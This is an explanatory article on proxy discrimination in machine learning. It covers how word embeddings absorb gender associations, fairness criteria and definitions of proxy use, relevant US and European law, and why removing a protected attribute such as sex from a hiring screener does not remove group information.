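# Proxy discrimination in learned representations after protected attributes are removed

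## How text becomes vectors and how group information enters them

Proxy discrimination in machine learning is unequal treatment by sex, race or another protected attribute through a proxy, which is other information that can stand in for the attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law or a fairness rule forbids unequal treatment. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples. Leaving the attribute out of the model's inputs to prevent discrimination is called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt and colleagues call it ineffective because the remaining features can still be used to predict the attribute.

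Suppose a company trains a model to screen job applications. The training data are ten years of résumés, each with a record of whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview, and the model learns to predict that invitation. Before training, the engineers delete the field that gives the applicant's sex. The screener is then an attribute-blind model, meaning that its inputs do not include the protected attribute, though they still include everything else the applicant wrote. The model needs numbers as input, so a program must first turn the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that a model has learned to represent a word, a text, an image or a person. Companies often use embeddings that someone else trained on a large body of general text, so information about sex can enter the screener before the company has trained anything.

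### Counting neighbours

Word embeddings rest on an old idea from linguistics, that words which appear in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to use this idea is to count the words that appear near a given word and treat those counts as a crude vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Embeddings*, count the four words on either side of each occurrence of a word in a corpus (a large collection of text). In their Wikipedia counts, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times.

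Raw counts mostly reward common words, since "the" turns up next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-and-neighbour pairs that consist of word w and neighbour c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain w and c, respectively. PMI is zero when the two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often.

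A toy corpus contains 10,000 word-and-neighbour pairs, and "nurse" is the word in 40 of them. The numbers are invented, and the logarithm is to base 2.

| Neighbour | Pairs with this neighbour | Expected with "nurse" by chance | Observed with "nurse" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 500 | 40 × 500 / 10,000 = 2 | 8 | log₂(8/2) = 2 |
| he | 1,000 | 40 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 4 | 2 | log₂(2/4) = −1 |

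"Nurse" and "she" appear together four times as often as chance predicts, while "nurse" and "he" appear together half as often as chance predicts. This pattern comes from the people who wrote the sentences, and counting recovers it without anyone labeling "nurse" as a female word. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* notes that PMI has a weakness with very infrequent words, which tend to get very high values, and that negative values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous.

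### Dot product, length and cosine

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. To compute the dot product, multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, "nurse" is (3, 4), "she" is (4, 3) and "he" is (4, −3). The dot product of "nurse" and "she" is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, which occurs when vectors point the same way. The dot product of "nurse" and "he" is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0, so their cosine is also 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

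If the vector for "she" were twice as long, at (8, 6), its dot product with "nurse" would double to 48, but the cosine would stay at 0.96. Researchers usually prefer the cosine because frequent words tend to have longer vectors, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, so raw dot products favour them whatever they mean. On a shortened version of the Wikipedia counts, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

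### How skip-gram and GloVe produce the vectors

A vector of raw counts has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero. Modern embeddings are short (50 to 1,000 numbers) and have few zeros. Skip-gram, a method in the word2vec software package, made them popular. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, the fast procedure for training skip-gram that most later work assumes.

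Training begins with two random vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. The program then reads through the corpus, pairing each word with its neighbours. For "nurse" in the sentence "The nurse said she would call", a window of two words on each side gives the true pairs (nurse, the), (nurse, said) and (nurse, she). For each true pair, the program also makes false pairs by matching "nurse" with k random words, such as "copper" or "seven". It estimates the probability that a pair is true by applying the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, to the dot product x of the pair's vectors. It then moves the vectors of a true pair slightly closer together, in proportion to 1 − σ(x), and those of a false pair slightly apart, in proportion to σ(x). After millions of sentences, the program discards the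 prediction task and keeps the vectors.

It is possible to work out where this pushing and pulling settles. A pair stops moving when the pulls from its real occurrences balance the pushes from its random ones:

observed count × (1 − σ(x)) = k × chance count × σ(x)

Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, the balance point is x = log(observed/chance) − log k, which is PMI minus a constant. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derived this result, which shows that a neural method with no explicit table of counts arrives at the same quantity as the table above. In the toy corpus, with k = 1 and natural logarithms, the ideal dot product of "nurse" with the neighbour vector for "she" is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and with the neighbour vector for "he" it is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The gap is log 8 ≈ 2.08 for any k.

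The result holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own value, and real vectors have too few. Levy and Goldberg used at most 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. Training therefore has to compress, and it tolerates larger errors on rare word pairs than on frequent ones. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), word2vec builds its d-dimensional vectors from the d leading patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a normalised co-occurrence table, and each extra dimension adds finer structure. That table is very nearly the PMI table, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows by expanding one in terms of the other. A regularity as widespread as the split between "he" and "she" contexts seems likely to survive heavy compression,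 but this is an inference from the theory that neither paper tests.

GloVe, the other widely used method, works directly from the counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) first tabulate how often each word occurs near each other word, then fit vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a correction term for each, comes close to the logarithm of their count. Their motivating example compares "ice" with "steam" in a corpus of six billion words and symbols. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water", which is related to both, has a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which is related to neither, has a ratio of 0.96. These ratios isolate what distinguishes the two words, and the same ratios for "she" and "he" isolate gender. In the toy corpus, "nurse" makes up 8 of the 500 pairs with "she" and 2 of the 1,000 with "he",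 a ratio of 8, whose logarithm is the gap of 2.08 found above.

### Why "nurse" ends up closer to "she" than the counts imply

Mikolov and colleagues noticed early on that word vectors capture relations without supervision, such as the one between a country and its capital. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris". Word vectors pick up information about gender in the same way. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a blog post by a co-author of the research it describes, reports that the closeness of 50 occupation words to feminine words was enough to accurately predict the share of women among American workers in each occupation.

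At least for GloVe, such an association can be traced to individual documents. GloVe's co-occurrence table is the sum of the tables for each document, so one can subtract a single document's table and estimate how the vectors would shift. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) did this for Simple English Wikipedia and twenty years of the *New York Times*. Its estimates closely predicted how removing documents changed the measured bias, which is fairly direct evidence that the bias comes from the text.

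The training method can also change the strength of associations found in the text. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and gave each word two gender scores, one computed from the corpus counts and one from the vectors. The two scores would agree if compression were perfect. Negative scores indicate a female association. "Nurse" scored −0.190 in the corpus and −1.047 in the vectors. "Doctor" also had a slight female association in the corpus, but it weakened from −0.135 to −0.059 in the vectors. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of association rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while for 200 randomly chosen neutral words it barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119.

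Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. Two words can have similar vectors because they occur together, or because they share neighbours even if they never occur together, which is second-order similarity. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" are close because both appear in sentences about cities, and "nurse" can likewise end up close to "woman" because the two words appear in similar contexts. For the résumé screener, checking how often a word appears beside "she" may therefore understate how strongly its vector is associated with women.

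### From vectors to a screening decision

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "nurse" has the same vector in "the nurse checked the chart" and "to nurse a grudge". Current language systems use contextual embeddings, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. These come from larger networks such as BERT, a language model that processes the whole sentence at once. Static embeddings still matter here because their mathematics is well understood and researchers developed most measurements of bias on them.

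Each résumé must be represented by a single vector. The crudest method is to average the vectors of its words, and language models can produce a better one. The screener is a classifier trained on these embeddings. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the résumé's vector by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through the logistic function to get a probability of an invitation. Training sets the weights so that these probabilities match the recruiters' past decisions as closely as possible. None of the weights is labeled "sex", but if some combination of the numbers separates women's résumés from men's, and recruiters invited men more often, putting weight on that combination can improve the match.

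An auditor can test whether such a combination exists with a probe, a small classifier that tests what a vector reveals. The auditor takes the same résumé vectors, obtains the applicants' sex from a separate record, trains the probe to predict sex from the vectors, and scores it on résumés it has not seen. The auditor then compares that score with the accuracy of making the same guess every time. If 60 per cent of applicants are men, always guessing "man" is right 60 per cent of the time, so a probe that reaches 85 per cent has found information about sex in the vectors. A successful probe shows that this information is available to the screener, but does not show whether the screener uses it. A failed probe rules out only the kind of predictor tried. A linear probe, which can only weight and add the numbers in a vector, may miss a pattern that a more flexible probe would find.

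Intrinsic measures score the representation itself. Examples are probe accuracy, the cosine between "nurse" and "she", and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares such cosines across lists of words. Extrinsic measures score the decisions or errors of a system that uses the representation, such as the share of women whom the screener puts forward. Jurafsky and Martin draw the same distinction for embeddings in general and regard extrinsic evaluation as more important. Intrinsic measures are easier to use because they require no finished system or applicants, but their value for fairness depends on whether they predict the extrinsic ones.

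### Two criteria for the decisions

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes it as requiring that the people who receive any given decision have the same demographics as the population they come from. If Ŷ = 1 means "selected" and A is the protected attribute, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

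Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. Among people who merit the favourable decision, the same share of each group should receive it. If Y = 1 means "merits selection", the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). Equalised odds is stricter and also requires equal rates of mistaken selection among those with Y = 0.

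A screener can satisfy one of the two criteria and violate the other. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. The screener selects 30 qualified and 5 unqualified women, and 45 qualified and 5 unqualified men. The selection rates are 35 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, so the screener violates statistical parity. The true positive rates are 30/40 and 45/60, both 75 per cent, so it satisfies equality of opportunity.

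Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity permits a company to choose its 50 men carefully and its 50 women by lottery, which can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few women. They also object that it forbids a perfect screener, which would select exactly the 40 qualified women and the 60 qualified men. Both objections assume that somebody knows who is qualified. In the résumé case, the label is a recruiter's past invitation. If recruiters passed over good women, an equal true positive rate only means that the screener selects the same share of the women they invited as of the men they invited. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore recommends statistical parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy, but warns that it misleads where the groups' true rates of qualification differ. An outsider may be unable to tell from the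 company's records which of these situations applies.

Both criteria depend only on the decisions, the outcomes and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and prove that no test of this kind can distinguish certain situations that differ in how the features, the attribute and the outcome depend on one another, even when one seems intuitively fair and another unfair. A gap of 15 percentage points in selection rates could come from a screener that relies on a stand-in for sex or from one that relies on relevant experience that fewer of the women have. Telling these apart requires knowing what the features represent and how the screener uses them.

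## What makes a feature a proxy and its use discriminatory

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys how researchers use the term and concludes that it has no one clear definition. Most definitions build on proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how accurately a feature, or a combination of features, can recreate the protected attribute. Proxy use means that the feature helps to produce the model's output. If a résumé names a women's college, the name can reveal the applicant's sex, but the screener uses it as a proxy only if it affects the score. A probe that recovers a protected attribute from a learned representation therefore shows proxy capacity, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

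### Nearly every feature has some capacity

Capacity comes in degrees, and it depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with the protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. An employer in Atlanta would have reason to call it a proxy, while a vendor selling the same screener worldwide would have reason not to. Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. For example, the language people speak at home is a much better predictor of whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in. The type of model matters too. If the attribute is the product of two features, a linear model will recreate it poorly. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests measuring capacity with the same type of model as the one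 in use.

Since most features correlate at least weakly with race, an auditor who required only capacity could call almost any feature a proxy. Requiring use as well may exclude few features, because some learning algorithms give a little weight to every feature that predicts the outcome. Some features that meet both requirements also look harmless. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia uses it. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it has far more to do with the disease than race does.

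The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz handle such cases by asking why the feature is useful. Their definition of proxy discrimination, discussed by Tschantz and by Weerts and colleagues, requires that the feature predict the outcome because of its link to the protected attribute. Part-time work would meet this requirement if it predicted fewer car insurance claims only because women work part-time more often and tend to drive more safely. The sickle-cell test does not meet it, because the test predicts anaemia in patients of any race.

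An auditor can test for a proxy by training the model twice, with and without the protected attribute. If the weight on part-time work drops when the model includes each driver's sex, the feature was probably standing in for sex. Tschantz warns that this check can mislead when two features carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common linear method, can give each feature a weight of 0.5 when it has both, but a weight of 1 to either one alone. Each then looks like a proxy for the other, and an auditor needs knowledge of the subject to tell which one is the proxy.

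### Searching the model for a component that tracks the group

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies inside the model. They treat the trained model as a program and split it into a component that computes an intermediate value and the rest, which takes that value as an input. In a decision tree that tests whether an applicant lives in certain postcodes, the result of that test is one such value. The model has proxy use of race if some component is both strongly associated with race and influential on the output.

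They measure the association between a component's value Q and the protected attribute A as

d(Q, A) = 1 − [H(Q | A) + H(A | Q)] / H(Q, A)

The conditional entropy H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about A that remains once Q is known. H(Q | A) is the uncertainty about Q once A is known, and H(Q, A) is the uncertainty about both together. The score is 0 when Q and A are independent and 1 when each determines the other. To measure influence, the auditor draws two people at random and replaces the first person's value of Q with the second person's, leaving the first person's other data unchanged. The influence of Q is the probability that this swap changes the decision. The auditor chooses one threshold for the score and another for the influence.

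The association has to run in both directions. Enough features together can predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way rule would prohibit most machine-learned models. Suppose a bank lends in two suburban postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly black. An applicant's postcode indicates race, but the bank uses only whether it is one of these two, which does not indicate race. Datta and colleagues find no proxy use in this case.

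They tried the method on census records for about 48,000 Americans. After removing gender, they trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair algorithm looks for a part of the offending component that it can replace with a constant with the least loss of accuracy. Here it kept the relationship split and replaced a lower split on education, which was enough to bring the component's influence below the threshold.

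The method needs the model's code because of a theorem about four properties that Datta and colleagues say a definition of proxy use ought to have. A model in which race influences the output should count as using race. Replacing race with a perfect predictor of race, or adding an input that the model ignores, should not change that verdict. A model whose inputs are all independent of race should never count as using it. The theorem is that no definition based only on which outputs follow from which inputs can have all four properties. For example, a model might output race minus "postcode group", where both are coded as 0 or 1 and are always equal. Changing race alone changes the output, so the model uses race. Replacing race with postcode group, its perfect predictor, makes the model subtract postcode group from itself. The output is then zero for everyone, so the model no longer counts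 as using race, which violates the requirement that the replacement leave the verdict unchanged.

The subtraction remains visible in the code. But whether the analysis finds a proxy then depends on how the program is written, so a dishonest engineer could hide a proxy by rewriting it. The search can also become unmanageable, because a screener that adds up 300 weighted numbers from an embedding has about 2³⁰⁰ partial sums, each of which could be a component. Datta and colleagues left deep learning models to future work.

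In their scheme, proxy use counts as proxy discrimination only if a person or institution, which they call a "normative judgment oracle," decides that the particular use is unacceptable.

### Changing the proxy and watching the output

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) assume a causal graph of the process that generated the data, in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for direct influence. A proxy is a variable that the analyst chooses to label as one and that lies on a directed path from the protected attribute, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way. One example is a person's name, which an experimenter can change on a résumé even though nobody can assign people a race in an experiment.

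A model with output Ŷ exhibits no proxy discrimination based on proxy Q if, for any two values q and q′,

P(Ŷ | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ | do(Q = q′))

The expression do(Q = q) means setting Q to q for everyone, so that Q no longer depends on its usual causes but still has its usual effects. This differs from selecting the people whose Q is already q, since they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

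Under this definition, leaving the proxy out of the inputs avoids proxy discrimination if no directed path runs from the proxy to any feature the model receives. The output depends only on those features, and setting the proxy changes only variables downstream of it, so the output stays the same.

The condition is hard to meet in practice because the model must be blind to the proxy, not just to the protected attribute. Deleting the name from a résumé would meet it only if the name had affected nothing else on the page. If earlier employers turned the applicant away because of the name, the name also affected the work history. The result also allows sex to affect the features through any path that avoids the labelled proxy.

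Kilbertus and colleagues call this permissive attitude the benevolent viewpoint. Under the opposite, sceptical viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which the attribute influences in a way that the analyst accepts. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. An analyst who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will see no discrimination along that path.

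Tschantz objects that a good proxy need not be an effect of its target. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could favour applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. This willingness is a good proxy for low healthcare costs because both result from good health, although neither causes the other.

### Four cases

The definitions come apart when applied to particular features. In the table, the screener deducts points for the women's college.

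| Case | Capacity and use (Tschantz) | Datta and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode that predicts race but has no weight | Capacity without direct use | No proxy use | Discrimination only if postcode affects other features in use |
| Membership of a women's college | Both | Depends on the thresholds | Discrimination |
| Strength test that the job requires | Both | Proxy use if the association is strong, but acceptable | Depends on whether the analyst labels the score a proxy |
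| Two proxies whose effects cancel | Both | Proxy use | None, if the analyst labels only the upstream one |

Postcodes can affect a screener's scores even if the screener gives them no weight, because people's postcodes affect which schools they attend, and the screener may give weight to schools. Setting everyone's postcode to a different value would then change the scores through schools, and Kilbertus and colleagues would call that proxy discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hiring model for software engineers gives little weight to an applicant's degree subject but great weight to years of programming, which the subject influences. This notion of use is too broad for an engineer deciding which input to delete, because deleting the postcode from the model's inputs would change nothing. It is more useful to someone asking whether residential segregation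 affects the decision.

The two-way measure d can understate how well a rare feature, such as attendance at a women's college, reveals an applicant's sex. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 10 of the women and none of the men went to such a college. The college on a résumé shows that the applicant is a woman, but knowing that an applicant is a woman is little help in predicting whether she went to one, so d is only 0.04. Influence is also low, because swapping the feature's value between two random applicants changes it only 9.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and so cannot change the decision more often than that. An auditor using ordinary thresholds could therefore pass a screener that rejected all ten women because of their college.

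In real data, a feature can have a low overall association with sex even when some of its values almost determine it. In the census records that Datta and colleagues used, Weerts and colleagues count 19,715 men and one woman with the value "husband", and 2,328 women and three men with the value "wife". But the association between relationship status and sex is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because values such as "unmarried" reveal much less. For features that are rare but revealing, a table of counts is more informative than an average over everyone.

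The strength test score correlates with sex and affects who gets the job, so both elements of proxy use are present. The formal definitions can't settle whether that use is discriminatory without a separate judgment. Datta and colleagues leave this judgment to an oracle, and Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst label the score either a proxy or a resolving variable. Prince and Schwarcz's definition handles this case better. If stronger workers do the job better within each sex, the score remains useful even when the model includes the applicant's sex, so its value does not come from standing in for sex.

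Whether selecting for strength is discriminatory therefore depends on whether the job requires it. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, recalls a 2021 case in which a trucking company had rejected women as drivers solely because of a test, with no evidence that the test related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, won the women relief while Burrows was its chair.

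Two proxies can cancel each other out. Suppose that attending a women's college adds an average of two mentions of women's organisations to a résumé, and that the screener adds two points for the college and deducts one for each mention. Sending an applicant to the college would leave her score unchanged on average, so Kilbertus and colleagues would find no proxy discrimination based on the college. Datta and colleagues change the college while holding the mentions fixed, which moves the score by two points, so they would find proxy use if the college is strongly enough associated with gender. If the analyst also labels the mentions a proxy, the causal definition used by Kilbertus and colleagues finds discrimination too, because editing the mentions changes the score without changing where anyone studied.

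Kilbertus and colleagues recommend this kind of cancellation as a repair. If the proxy Q raises a feature X by β, a model that uses only X − βQ removes the proxy's effect on X. The model must receive the proxy to make this correction, so blindness can prevent it. The correction also requires the true causal effect β. A simple regression of mentions on college attendance would misestimate β if women who went elsewhere also mention women's organisations more often than men do.

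In a less innocent example from Datta and colleagues, a bank prefers applicants from white postcodes, then evens out its approval rates by also approving people who showed little interest in a loan and would probably decline one. Race and approval are now unrelated, so a check for statistical parity would find no disparity, although the bank still sorts people by race. Their definition handles this case well. When the correction is made in good faith, the causal definition seems the better guide, but only while the relationship that produces the cancellation holds among new applicants.

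### How the law divides the matter

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination or explicit use of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a group without adequate justification. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars assume that deleting the attribute avoids disparate treatment unless someone chose the features to disadvantage a group. Most algorithmic proxies therefore fall under disparate impact. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts that this doctrine began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* and that Congress later wrote it into statute. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma that had little to do with competence in the jobs.

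An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity. Several scholars whom Tschantz cites think this defence protects almost any machine-learned model, since training selects features because they predict the target. Others reply that the employer should have to show that the scores explain job performance rather than merely correlate with it. The defence is weaker for the résumé screener, because it predicts recruiters' past invitations and nobody has tested it against job performance.

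UK and EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. It requires no intent, and an employer generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact and is lawful if the employer has a proportionate justification. Whether using a proxy counts as direct discrimination can therefore decide the case.

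Weerts and colleagues argue that using some algorithmic proxies is discriminatory. Courts already treat certain criteria as "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. UK judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though not everyone with the characteristic must be disadvantaged. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 were disadvantaged, which satisfied the test. A combination of features can also satisfy it. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, its former pupils above a certain age are all men. A learning algorithm could find such a combination without anyone noticing. The claimant must also show that the criterion was used, meaning that it significantly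 influenced the outcome.

By this reasoning, deducting points for a women's college is probably direct discrimination, even though it scores very low on Datta and colleagues' measure. The strength test is at most indirect discrimination, since some men fail it too, and an unused postcode did not affect anyone's outcome. The cancelling proxies are a harder case. An applicant rejected because of the college criterion could presumably sue even if the group totals balanced. Tschantz notes that in the United States, the EEOC's policy was to bring cases only when the overall result showed a disparity, but private plaintiffs could challenge a single component.

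Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. Courts have applied the idea of an inextricable link intuitively and not always consistently. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs can be direct discrimination, although some wearers are making a political point. It has also held that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin. Nobody knows how complicated a combination of features judges would accept. Most of what an embedding reveals about sex is probabilistic, so a screener that relies on it would more likely face a claim of indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify.

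The US government is withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give it low priority, and on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion declaring the EEOC's guidelines on it unconstitutional. According to the department's press release, the opinion requires employers to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. In Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the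 opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works. The Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and its ruling could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

Detecting a proxy usually requires data on people's sex or race, and the rules on such data are also changing. The EEOC has moved to end the workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers must file each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). EU data protection law restricts the processing of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools. They may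 process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not suffice and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

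## Why deleting the protected attribute leaves the group recoverable

The appeal of attribute-blind models rests on a short argument. For the résumé screener it runs as follows:

1. The screener can treat men and women differently only if its scores vary with sex.
2. Its scores depend only on its inputs.
3. Once the engineers delete the sex field, the inputs contain no information about sex.
4. The screener therefore cannot treat men and women differently.

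The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two are true, but the premise that the inputs contain no information about sex is false. Whether the remaining columns still track sex after the sex column is deleted depends on the applicants. If the remaining inputs were statistically independent of sex, every score computed from them would be too, and the screener would satisfy statistical parity whatever its weights. The inputs are usually not independent of sex, because other features repeat part of what the deleted column recorded. The literature calls this redundant encoding.

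Whether the screener uses the remaining group information depends on the labels it learns from. If that information doesn't help predict the labels, blindness could still be defended even though the group is recoverable.

### Many weak clues

Redundant encoding can arise from many weakly informative features, without any single revealing one such as attendance at a women's college. Suppose half the applicants are women and each résumé has several yes-or-no features that independently match the applicant's sex 60 per cent of the time. One such feature predicts sex only slightly better than a coin toss. Going by the majority of three features gives the right answer if all three match (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8 per cent. The same calculation gives about 85 per cent for 25 features and about 98 per cent for 101.

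These figures assume that each feature is right or wrong independently of the others. Real features overlap, since someone who mentions one team sport is more likely to mention another. If all 101 features were copies of one feature, the vote would be right only 60 per cent of the time. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1 among people of the same sex, the vote would be right at most about 74 per cent of the time, by a normal approximation, however many features there were. The variety of the features therefore matters as much as their number, and free text contains a wide variety.

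A logistic classifier's weighted sum already acts as a vote among the features, so nobody has to program one. Each independent feature that points to the correct group 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds for the group it points to by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, if 15 of 25 such features point to "woman" and 10 to "man", the odds that the person is a woman are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. An engineer who checked the features one by one would find none predictive enough to seem worth deleting.

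### How the deleted attribute returns through the weights

Suppose that recruiters rated past applicants by the rule

y = a·x + b·g

where x is 1 if the résumé mentions a team sport and g is 1 if the applicant is a man. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so recruiters gave one point for the sport and two for being a man. The engineers delete g and fit a regression of y on x alone. The fitted coefficient is cov(x, y)/var(x), and substituting the rule for y gives

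coefficient on x = a + b × cov(x, g)/var(x)

The fraction at the end is the slope from a regression of g on x. If men make up 75 per cent of the applicants who mention a team sport and 25 per cent of those who don't, the slope is 0.5 and the coefficient is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. This equals the difference between the two groups' mean ratings, which are 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 for applicants who mention the sport and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for those who don't. With g removed, half the weight on the sport comes from its correlation with being a man. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

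If half of all applicants mention a team sport, three-quarters of the men and one-quarter of the women do. On average, the recruiters rated men 2.5 points higher than women. The blind model scores men 1 point higher, and a model that gave the sport only its proper weight of 1 would score them 0.5 points higher. Deleting g therefore removed most of the gap, but half of what remains comes from the recruiters' preference for men.

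The same thing happens with any number of features. The best prediction of y from x alone is

a·x + b·P(g = 1 | x)

so the blind model adds b times the probability that the applicant is a man, given everything else in the résumé. With one weak feature, that probability is either 25 or 75 per cent. With 101 independent features like those in the voting example, it is close to 0 or 1 for most applicants, and the blind model's scores are close to those of a model that has the sex field.

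Inferring sex does not improve the model's accuracy if b is 0, meaning that past decisions did not depend on sex once the other features are known. The model cannot infer sex if the probability of being a given sex, based on the other features, is the same for everyone, meaning that there are no proxies. If neither condition holds, training for accuracy pushes the model to guess sex from the other features. Kilbertus and colleagues give a causal condition for removing the attribute to work, which is related to the no-proxies condition.

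Omitting g can also cancel the weight on a useful feature. If recruiters had deducted two points from men, the sport's coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, even though the recruiters valued the sport.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested how much deletion achieves on 397,340 online biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography begins by stating the person's occupation, and classifiers had to predict which of 28 occupations it was from the rest of the text. The researchers used three kinds of classifier: one used a list of the words present, another used the average of their static embeddings, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order. They trained each kind once on that text unchanged and once after deleting first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and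 "Mr".

With the gender words present, the word-list classifier recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start with a pool even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the true positive rate tended to be higher for whichever sex was in the majority.

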